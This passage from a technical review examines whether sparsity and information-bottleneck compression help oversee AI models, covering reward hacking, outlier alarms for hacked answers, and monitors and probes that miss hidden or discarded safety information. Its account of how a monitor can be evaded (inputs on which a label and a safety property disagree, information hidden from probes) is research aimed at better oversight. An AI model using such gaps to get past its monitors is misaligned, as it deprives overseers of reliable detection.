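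They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, while holding every deleted node at its average activation. At comparable pre-training loss, the circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its nonzero weights).

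Ablating everything except the circuit preserved performance on the task, which is unsurprising because the search selected for this. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is better evidence that the model relies on it.

Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability made these errors. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation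 than the circuits' small size.

Making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say the approach is unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they edited the quotation-mark type in the sparse model and translated the edit to the dense model, the dense model's prediction changed as expected, but a second test had a weaker effect.

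Other researchers are trying to avoid sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on extracting circuits from existing dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in an ordinary model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides. If this holds widely, some circuits may be traceable without special training.

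### Whether the circuits are faithful

The main objection to the 16-fold result is that the search may find circuits that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

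Drori also found nodes that changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences that mention a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people were the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time in those cases.

Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. His searches also set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than holding the nodes at their average values but may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter on the post suggested removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions. Until someone repeats the size comparison with a more faithful search, the 16-fold figure is better evidence that small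 circuits can do these tasks than that the models use those circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function describing those places. To test the function, they restored the weight only where the function returned true. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of its effect on the loss, and if restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to return true at no more than half of all positions.

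They tested nonzero weights from the models' MLP layers. The stricter test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

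The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass, but about 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model still failed. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the four models' ranking stayed the same.

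Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions can also test only nearby tokens, so they would fail to describe a weight that responds to meaning, even if a person could describe it easily.

### Absorption and lost hierarchy

Sparse autoencoders are prone to feature absorption, in which an entry for a general concept stops firing on cases that a more specific entry covers. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), an entry for female names fires for every female name except Lily, because Lily has its own entry. The sparsity penalty rewards this because one fewer entry is active whenever Lily appears. A monitor that relies on the general entry therefore misses some cases, and an overseer can't easily predict which ones.

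*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a standard test for absorption. Researchers train a linear probe to recognise, for example, words that start with S. They look for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main "starts with S" entry misses, then check whether another active entry points in the probe's direction.

Ayonrinde and Pearce's framework shows why the sparsest description here is not the shortest. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. Separate entries for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" average 0.5 active entries per input and take 1.62 bits to send. An entry for "animal", with "bird" sent only when "animal" is active, averages 0.75 active entries but takes 1.5 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the first version, whose general animal entry leaves out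 birds, while minimising description length favours the hierarchy.

Too much sparsity can also erase the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite failure, in which "fruit" replaces "apple" and "banana". In their model, k specific concepts are active at once. They share a general direction, and each adds a distinguishing part of size α. With a penalty of λ per active entry, coding every concept costs λk. Coding only the general direction costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

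λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two active concepts, the threshold is 0.5. When the penalty is higher than that, an autoencoder lowers its loss by recording "fruit" and losing the difference between apples and bananas. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, and trained autoencoders roughly matched it in 12 of 16. The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found the expected correlations in Pythia-160m only after replacing the measure they had preregistered. They chose the new measure before testing it on unseen word families.

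Several groups have proposed remedies. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, which encourages the smallest to keep general concepts. *Tree SAE* also builds in a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages the same entries to fire consistently across inputs.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis to break up words that often occur together. With 20 active entries per token, this raised a Matryoshka autoencoder's absorption score, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160m. Allowing 160 active entries without masking raised it to 97.4. Using less sparsity therefore improved the score far more than masking did, but it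 gave the reader eight times as many active entries to interpret.

It is still unclear how common absorption is. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet reconciled qualitative reports of it with stricter quantitative measurements.

### Features that match but never fire

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if the direction of a dictionary entry nearly matches it, for example with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Bal used a toy network with known features to test whether such entries also fire when the feature is present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching entry that never fired for them, even though both similarities exceeded 0.999. The figure was 3 of 18 in a poorly trained autoencoder and 1 of 7 in a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Removing such an entry doesn't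 change the output, because its activation is already zero.

Both failures in the well-trained autoencoder came from pairs of features that shared an axis but had opposite signs. The autoencoder learned one entry for each axis, and an entry can fire only for positive values, so it detected one feature and missed the other. Pushing the entry in the negative direction still changed the output as if the missed feature were present. An overseer who successfully steered the model with an entry could therefore wrongly conclude that the entry would also work as a monitor.

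Better training doesn't remove this kind of failure, but a simple check detects it. Before relying on an entry, an evaluator can run the model on inputs that contain the feature, count how often the entry fires, and measure what changes after removing the entry. Bal's samples are too small to show how often the problem occurs in large models.

### How much of this is information theory

A sparsity penalty can sometimes favour readable coordinates, whereas the information bottleneck scores all reversible re-encodings equally. Suppose a is 1 for half of inputs, and s, which marks a harmful request, is independently 1 for only one input in 100. The code (a, s) then has 0.51 active values on average, while the code (a, t), where t is 1 when a and s differ, has 1. Both codes hold 1.08 bits of information, but the readable one, (a, s), gets the lower sparsity penalty. If s were also 1 for half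 of inputs, both codes would average one active value and get the same penalty. The benefit depends on the assumption that meaningful features are rare, which the number of bits alone doesn't capture.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are only loosely information-theoretic, since they are trained to balance reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. Ayonrinde and Pearce use description length to choose among trained autoencoders, and leave adding it to the training loss for future work. Training an autoencoder also doesn't change I(X;Z), the mutual information between the original model's inputs and its representations.

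Weight sparsity has a closer connection to description length, because specifying the position of each nonzero weight in a model with N weights takes roughly log₂ N bits. But shorter descriptions don't explain the results, since when Gao and colleagues made a model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, specifying their positions took more bits, yet both capability and interpretability improved. A more likely explanation is that each neuron had fewer connections to trace. Like pruning, the method doesn't limit what information about the input the activations retain.

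## Checking what compression has thrown away

Unlike sparsity, the information bottleneck limits what a representation keeps about its input, so anyone who monitors a compressed model needs to know what is missing. The objective removes whatever the target doesn't require, including facts an overseer may need. Most of the direct evidence about this comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

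### What the target leaves out

In the three-bit example, the minimal representation for the label a is Z = a. If the safety bit s, which marks a harmful request, is independent of a, a monitor that reads only Z cannot detect harmful requests better than chance.

Safety properties often correlate with the label to some extent, which makes the loss harder to notice. Suppose s agrees with a for 90% of inputs, and each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The minimal representation is still Z = a, but it now carries some information about s:

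I(Z;s) = H(s) − H(s|a) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Compression discards the other 0.47 bits, so the monitor's best strategy is to report that s equals a, which is correct for 90% of inputs. In half of the remaining cases, the request is harmful but a = 0, so the monitor misses one harmful request in ten. A larger probe or more training data can't fix this, because a harmful and a harmless request with the same label produce the same Z.

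The rarer the disagreements, the smaller the loss looks:

| How often a and s disagree | Bits about s kept | Bits about s lost | Monitor's overall accuracy | Accuracy when a and s disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 99% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 0% |

Someone trying to get a harmful request past the monitor would look for inputs on which a and s disagree, so these inputs may be much more common in an attack than in ordinary use.

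The objective drops s even though keeping it would add only 0.047 to the loss when β = 0.1. Storing (a, s) takes 1.47 bits instead of 1, and the extra 0.47 bits don't help to predict a. Making s part of the target would keep it.

An overseer can estimate before training how much information about s compression would discard. If each input has one correct label Y, the ideal Z carries the same information as Y, so the information lost about s is H(s|Y). Estimating this takes only a sample of inputs labeled with both Y and s. A real network may keep more information than the ideal one, so the estimate may overstate the loss.

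With noisy labels, such as human ratings, the value of β matters too, and rare properties are more likely to be discarded than common ones. Suppose raters always reject an answer that contains a dangerous instruction, and otherwise accept or reject at random. If half of all answers contain such an instruction, recording whether it is present takes 1 bit and removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the rating, so recording it improves the objective only if β is below 0.31. If only one answer in 100 contains one, recording it takes 0.08 bits on average and removes about 0.01, so β has to be below 0.12. A network trained with β = 0.2 would therefore record the instruction in the first case but not in the second, although raters always reject it in both.

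### Reward models and their target

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. If the first answer scores one point higher, this probability is 73%.

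Reward hacking is when the language model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. For example, raters tend to like detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

The target here is people's recorded preferences, which are already an incomplete account of what they want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity. In a simple case of Cao's result, there are M equally likely things that a person might want, and feedback carries at most C bits about which one it is. A learner then picks the wrong one with a probability of at least

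1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the learner is wrong at least half the time. More labels alone can't lower this minimum error rate while C and M stay the same. A bottleneck inside the reward model can't restore information missing from the feedback, and may remove more.

### Compression as a warning system

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a variational bottleneck to a reward model. The encoder is a language model that reads the prompt and the answer, and a small network computes the score from the noisy code. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, training minimises

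−log σ(r₁ − r₂) + β · (rate of the preferred answer + rate of the rejected answer)

The aim of the compression is to keep what people care about and filter out irrelevant cues such as length. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a code with 128 dimensions and a β of 0.1 worked best.

"InfoRM: Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling" uses simulations to observe reward hacking directly. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and its judgments became the training labels for smaller reward models. In one version, 25% of these labels were deliberately reversed. When the smaller model was a standard reward model, the score it gave the language model kept rising while the larger model's rating of the answers fell, whereas both rose with InfoRM.

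They also trained on real human preferences. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 chose the answers of the language model trained with InfoRM in 54.5% of comparisons and those of the one trained with a standard reward model in 12.0%; the rest were ties. The InfoRM-trained model's answers were also shorter, which suggests that the bottleneck weakened the preference for length.

The finding most relevant to oversight is that hacked answers tended to be outliers in the compressed space. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this into a statistical test:

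1. Encode answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and record the mean and spread of their codes.
2. Encode each new answer and compute its Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. If codes normally vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.
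3. Flag the answer if a normal one would be that far away less than 1% of the time, assuming the normal codes are Gaussian.
4. Track the proportion of flagged answers during training.

When a standard reward model guided the training, this proportion started low and rose sharply as outliers appeared. The pattern held for four language models. Ordinary Euclidean distance didn't separate hacked answers from normal ones. In the internal space of a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

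This is the best case for compression as an aid to oversight, because it gives a warning without requiring anyone to interpret individual features. But the evidence covers fairly crude hacks, which GPT-4 identified from a preset list of patterns: excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and verbose or repetitive text. The standard reward model also had no narrow layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of having fewer dimensions. The same architecture with β = 0 would be a better control. The researchers excluded the most extreme normal answers to make the rest closer to Gaussian, so the true false-alarm rate may be above 1%.

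Such an alarm is also unusually well suited to catching reward hacking, because the score depends only on Z and the language model can't raise its score without changing Z. If an answer becomes more harmful but its score stays the same, Z may not change, and the alarm could miss it.

Results were weaker on prompts about harmful requests, where some hacking remained. Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with a standard reward model plus the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, InfoRM lost for two of the four language models, 29.7% to 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 25.1% to 27.3% with Llama3-8B. Adding a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance reversed both results.

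### Why a bottleneck can keep a spurious cue

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested InfoRM against a planted cue by adding the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right." to some answers in the training data. In their hardest setting, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was on the preferred answer. They then tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase on the worse answer. The standard model was right 79.7% of the time, InfoRM 84.0%, and their own method 86.2%. InfoRM beat the standard model in all nine settings.

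They argue that a general bottleneck still can't guarantee that a bias is removed, because the objective contains no term for the bias. The arithmetic supports them. In the pairs that contained the phrase, its position carried about 0.12 bits of information about which answer was preferred, so it was not a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, which requires independence from the target. The bottleneck favors cues that help most to predict the label for each bit stored, whether they are spurious or genuine. A flattering phrase that predicts preferences well can therefore be kept while a safety property that rarely affects preferences is discarded.

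Li and colleagues instead penalise the information that the reward model's internal values carry about a named attribute, such as length or flattery. This gives more control, but only over biases that someone has named in advance.

### Safety features on either side of the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla studied reward models that had a bottleneck and were trained on safety-oriented preference data. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck, then tracked which features survived at different values of β. Spurious features fell by 100%, but safety-relevant features also became weaker. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, models without the bottleneck scored higher on average than the compressed model with the best β.

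They conclude that bottlenecks distil safety concepts and produce highly specialised safety auditors, but greatly reduce general ability. The claim about safety doesn't follow from weakened features. Suppose a layer holds 1 bit about safety and 9 bits about spurious cues before the bottleneck, and 0.5 bits about safety and nothing else after it. Safety has gone from 10% of the contents to 100%, so the representation is more specialised, but a monitor that reads it has half as much information about safety. Calling the model a better auditor would require evidence that it judges safety cases more accurately than the standard model, which a lower average score across all categories can't provide.

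The figure of 100% means that the autoencoder found none of the spurious features after the bottleneck, which is weaker than showing that no information about them remains. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, notes that sparse autoencoders leave some of the variation in reward unexplained even when all their features are included. A feature can also seem to vanish because the second autoencoder split it up or failed to learn it. The safety features may likewise only seem weaker, so it would be useful to probe for each property before and after the bottleneck.

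The RewardBench result conflicts with that of Miao and colleagues, who found that InfoRM scored higher than a standard model for all four language models (68.7% against 64.9% for Llama2-7B, for example). The difference may come from the training targets. Miao and colleagues trained on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas a bottleneck trained mainly on safety preferences would discard much of what makes one ordinary answer better than another. If so, Liu and Shukla's result is what the theory predicts for a narrow target, and it doesn't show that every bottleneck has the same drawback. Training both kinds of model on both kinds of data would show whether this explanation is right.

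A model can store unwanted information separately instead of deleting it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's representation into two codes. The score depends only on the first. The second is for attributes such as length and flattery, and training discourages it from containing anything that predicts preferences. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both codes, which discourages the network from losing information.

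Yang and colleagues designed this to make reward models more robust, but it could also help an overseer. In the 90% example, the first code would hold a. The second couldn't hold s, because s predicts a, but it could hold t, which is 1 when a and s disagree and is independent of a. Storing t takes 0.47 bits, exactly the amount an ordinary bottleneck loses. The monitor would have to read both codes, because neither alone determines s. A property that barely changes the original representation could still disappear, because the second code has its own rate penalty and the reconstruction term measures squared error.

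### Compression from fine-tuning alone

Reward models can also become more compressed even when their training objective has no compression penalty. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as better. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. They then tested all the models on 799 pairs covering eight kinds of advice.

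They measured compression as the angle between the activations for sound and harmful answers at the last token, where the model computes its score. The results for the reward model based on Llama were:

| Model | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Prefers the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.6° | 0% |
| Polite medical advice (control) | about 4° | 9.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | about 3.5–4° | 87.6% |
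| Harmful financial advice | about 3.5–4° | 97.6% |

The control compressed about as much as the versions trained on harmful advice, but it still usually preferred sound advice. The activations differed in direction. Before fine-tuning, the activations for sound answers were 14.9° closer than those for harmful answers to the direction that the model rewards. After the control training, they were still 1.2° closer. After training on harmful advice, the activations for harmful answers were closer, by 1.1° to 1.4°.

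The compression also came before the shift in preference. After 10 of 63 training steps, about 70% of the original difference in direction had disappeared, but the models preferred the harmful answer in fewer than 9% of pairs. In a related experiment, Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama language model directly on the same preferences. It came to favour the harmful answers in about 70% of pairs, while the angle between sound and harmful answers grew from 19° to more than 50°.

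A deterministic network can still encode a distinction in a tiny difference, so a smaller angle does not necessarily mean fewer bits. The reward scores suggest that the change was partly a matter of scale. In the control, the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3, but its spread across pairs also fell, so the lead roughly halved when measured in standard deviations, from 2.8 to 1.3. Still, a monitor that kept a fixed threshold from the original model would stop working, and a small amount of noise would cause more errors.

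The main lesson is that an overseer can't tell from the amount of compression whether a model's preferences are safe. The evidence is limited, though, because nearly every configuration was a single training run and both reward models came from the same developer. The control wasn't entirely neutral, since the more polite answers also tended to be vaguer and more reassuring. Puri and Prakash note that they did not show compression is necessary for preferences to flip.

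### The same problem in image classifiers

Image classifiers can ignore differences that people consider decisive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) called this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They demonstrated it with classifiers that can run backwards, from internal values to an image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining internal values of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had the class scores of the first.

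They traced it partly to the standard classification loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but doesn't require it to use all of it. If two cues always agree in the training data, the network can learn to use only one. If the cues later disagree, as with a and s, the unused cue may be the one that matters.

Feature collapse is a related problem in detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier may map an input unlike its training data to the same region of its representation space as familiar inputs, because the features that make it unusual don't help with the original task. A detector that uses this representation then treats the input as normal. A common remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink the distance between different inputs, which works against compression.

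The InfoRM results, in which compression made abnormal answers easier to spot, seem to contradict this, but the two cases differ in which properties are abnormal. Compression can make unusual values stand out in the properties the target requires, because it reduces the irrelevant variation around them, but it hides unusual values in all other properties. Overseers therefore have to test an outlier alarm on the specific kinds of abnormality it should catch.

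### A before-and-after check

The check starts with a list of what the overseer must be able to detect, drawn up before training. For a chatbot, this might include malicious intent, dangerous instructions, flattery and signs that the user is a child. Each property needs its own labelled examples, since the preference labels may not reflect it. The overseer can then proceed as follows:

1. Count how often each property occurs with each value of the target, and estimate H(s|Y). A high value means the target gives the network little reason to keep the property.
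2. Train the model at several values of β, including 0, with more than one random seed for each.
3. For every model, train the same type of probe on the layer before the bottleneck and on Z, with the same number of examples.
4. Test the probes on new inputs, and report the results separately for cases in which the property and the target disagree.
5. Test pairs of inputs that differ only in the property. If Z changes no more than its own noise would explain, the bottleneck is ignoring the difference.
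6. Choose the largest β at which every property on the list is still detectable, even if a larger one gives better accuracy on the main task.

Disagreement cases usually have to be collected deliberately. If they make up one input in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten. A monitor that catches all ten could still miss about a quarter of such cases. If it caught all 300 in a larger set, its miss rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. These figures apply only to cases like those in the test, so the set should include examples from people who are trying to fool the monitor.

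Average scores can't replace these separate results. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack on a reward model's training data that greatly reduced the model's safety but barely affected its chat performance. Similarly, Puri and Prakash's reward models lost only about five points overall on RewardBench 2 after learning to prefer harmful advice.

The two probes together indicate where a property was lost:

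| Probe before the bottleneck | Probe on Z | Likely explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Z kept the property | Monitor Z, and repeat the check after any retraining |
| Works | Fails | The bottleneck removed the property or made it harder to read | Add it to the target, lower β, or monitor the earlier layer |
| Fails | Fails | The encoder never represented the property clearly | Change the encoder or its training data |

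Monitoring the earlier layer is often the easiest fix, but it gives up the simpler representation that compression was meant to provide. It also shows what information was available to the model, which may differ from what the model used. A failed probe on Z is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the property may still be there in a form the probe can't detect.

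## Checking what remains hidden in a compressed representation

A failed probe shows only that one kind of probe, trained on a certain number of examples, could not recover the property from Z. If Z still encodes the property in another form, the network's later layers may still use it.

### What a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing. Their measure, usable information, therefore depends on the set V of predictors that the reader can choose from:

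I_V(Z→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|Z)

H_V(s|Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V achieves on the property s when it sees Z, and H_V(s) is the lowest loss without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals I(Z;s).

Suppose s is a fair bit, the best linear probe predicts s from Z no better than guessing, and the best small neural network is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Then Z holds 0 usable bits about s for the linear probe and 0.53 for the network. I(Z;s) is at least 0.53 bits and could be as high as 1. The XOR code (a, t) showed the same kind of gap between readers.

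Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it makes the plans readable, and the layers of a network can likewise make s readable. A probe may therefore fail on one layer and succeed on a later one, even though the later layer can't contain more information about s. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the predictors aren't too complex.

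Only an upper limit on the information about s, such as the rate of a noisy layer, can show that s is gone for every reader, no matter how many probes fail. Xu and colleagues showed the risk of relying on failed probes using three fairness datasets. They trained encoders to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other families. The attribute was usually well hidden from the family used in training, but the others could extract more of it.

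### Attributes that survive training and removal

Networks often keep information that their task doesn't seem to need. Song and Shmatikov (2019) called this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained small image and text classifiers on simple tasks, froze them, and trained a separate attack network to predict an unrelated attribute from the last layer before the output. The attack network's dataset was half the size of the original training set.

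They also tried two ways of removing the attribute. The first was adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict the attribute during training and the encoder learns to make it fail. The second minimised, in the notation used here,

prediction loss + β · I(X;Z) + λ · I(Z;s)

so it combined the information bottleneck with a penalty on the named attribute. The table shows how often the attacker was right:

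| Task and hidden attribute | Guessing | No removal | Adversarial removal | Bottleneck plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face; which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Gender from a face; race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Indoor or outdoor; which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

The compression term seems to have caused most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy. Raising β made the attacker less accurate, although too high a value could stop the network from learning its main task. On three of the datasets, raising λ, the weight on the named attribute, didn't make the attacker less accurate. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the method's approximation of the penalty, which includes rebuilding the input from Z and s and so favors a Z that keeps detail.

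Some information that seemed to be gone was only harder to read. Song and Shmatikov trained a new network to predict the attribute, then trained a small translator to convert the censored representation into an approximation of that network's internal values. After adversarial removal, attacking the translated version raised accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the original 62.2%. After the bottleneck, it raised accuracy on identity from 10.6% to 16.4%.

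They concluded that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks. The face results support this, but the scene results are less clear, because the bottleneck brought the attacker's accuracy close to that of guessing, even with the translator (3.1%), and reduced accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 points. The results for gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race are more troubling for an overseer. Attackers could still predict race from these classifiers' representations of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy. Nobody could have removed race during training, because it never varied in the training data.

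Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's score during training can understate how much a representation reveals. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the representation. The race labels were automatic estimates based on the author's language and location, so they partly reflect dialect. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. This attacker was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on new tweets. When the network was trained without an adversary, the attacker was right 64.5% of the time.

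Experiments ruled out the explanation that the encoder had hidden race only in its training examples. The adversary probably did worse than the attacker because the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary never has a fixed code to learn. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties didn't reliably help. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task.

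An accuracy of 56% shows only that the representation carries an average of at least about 0.01 bits of information about race per tweet, but the amount varies widely between authors. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%). Many of these tweets contained rare words or phrasings typical of one group.

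Both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards. Researchers have recently asked a similar question about unlearning, which is meant to delete chosen knowledge from a trained language model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a decoder on the hidden states of each layer to write out the supposedly deleted answers, then tests it on held-out questions. It argues that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while the answers remain fully decodable from its hidden states.

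*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. After either one, its readout of the model's knowledge falls to the level for facts the model never knew, while the readout still detects answers that a model is only concealing. But the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), networks trained to recognise logical clauses easily relearned an erased clause from examples of that clause alone, which suggests that traces of the clause remained in the weights. A probe that reads only activations could miss such traces.

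### Units that carry more than their names suggest

Concept bottleneck models, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, are a good test of these problems because each part of the representation is meant to have a known meaning. An encoder computes a unit for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" for photographs of birds. Each unit Zⱼ is trained to predict its labelled concept Cⱼ, and a label predictor uses the units to predict the target, such as the species. A user can read the units as an explanation, or correct one and see whether the prediction changes.

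But this training doesn't stop a unit from encoding more than its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

Suppose the target is (a, s) but the concept list contains only a. The unit for a could take these values:

| a | s | Unit for a |
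|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Rounding the unit always gives the correct value of a, so its concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can also recover s from the second decimal place. This is leakage, because the unit carries 2 bits and its concept label accounts for only one of them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In inter-concept leakage, a unit carries more information about another concept than its own concept's label does, so I(Zᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). In task leakage, a unit carries more information about the target than its concept's label does, so I(Zⱼ;Y) > I(Cⱼ;Y). The example is task leakage, because the unit carries 2 bits about the target while its label, *a*, carries 1.

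The difference between 0.99 and 0.91 in the example encodes s, but a person reading it would probably take the two values for levels of confidence in a. Intervening on a is also misleading. People usually switch a concept on by setting its unit to the 95th percentile of its normal values, and off by setting it to the 5th. Here those values are 0.99 and 0.01, so correcting a also changes s. If the true s is 0, someone who correctly switches a on gives the label predictor a false signal about s.

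One way to detect leakage is to compare the model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how much the model exceeds that limit. In the example, knowing the true value of a doesn't help predict s, so the best possible accuracy is 50%, while the leaky model can reach 100%. This method misses leaked information that doesn't improve accuracy.

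### A penalty for what the concept doesn't explain

Almudévar and colleagues address this with the minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information a unit carries about the input beyond what its concept explains. This quantity is 1 bit in the example and would be zero if the unit stored only *a*. The term is Fischer's conditional penalty, applied to each unit separately with a concept in place of the target.

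As in the VIB, a computable upper bound replaces the exact quantity:

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))]

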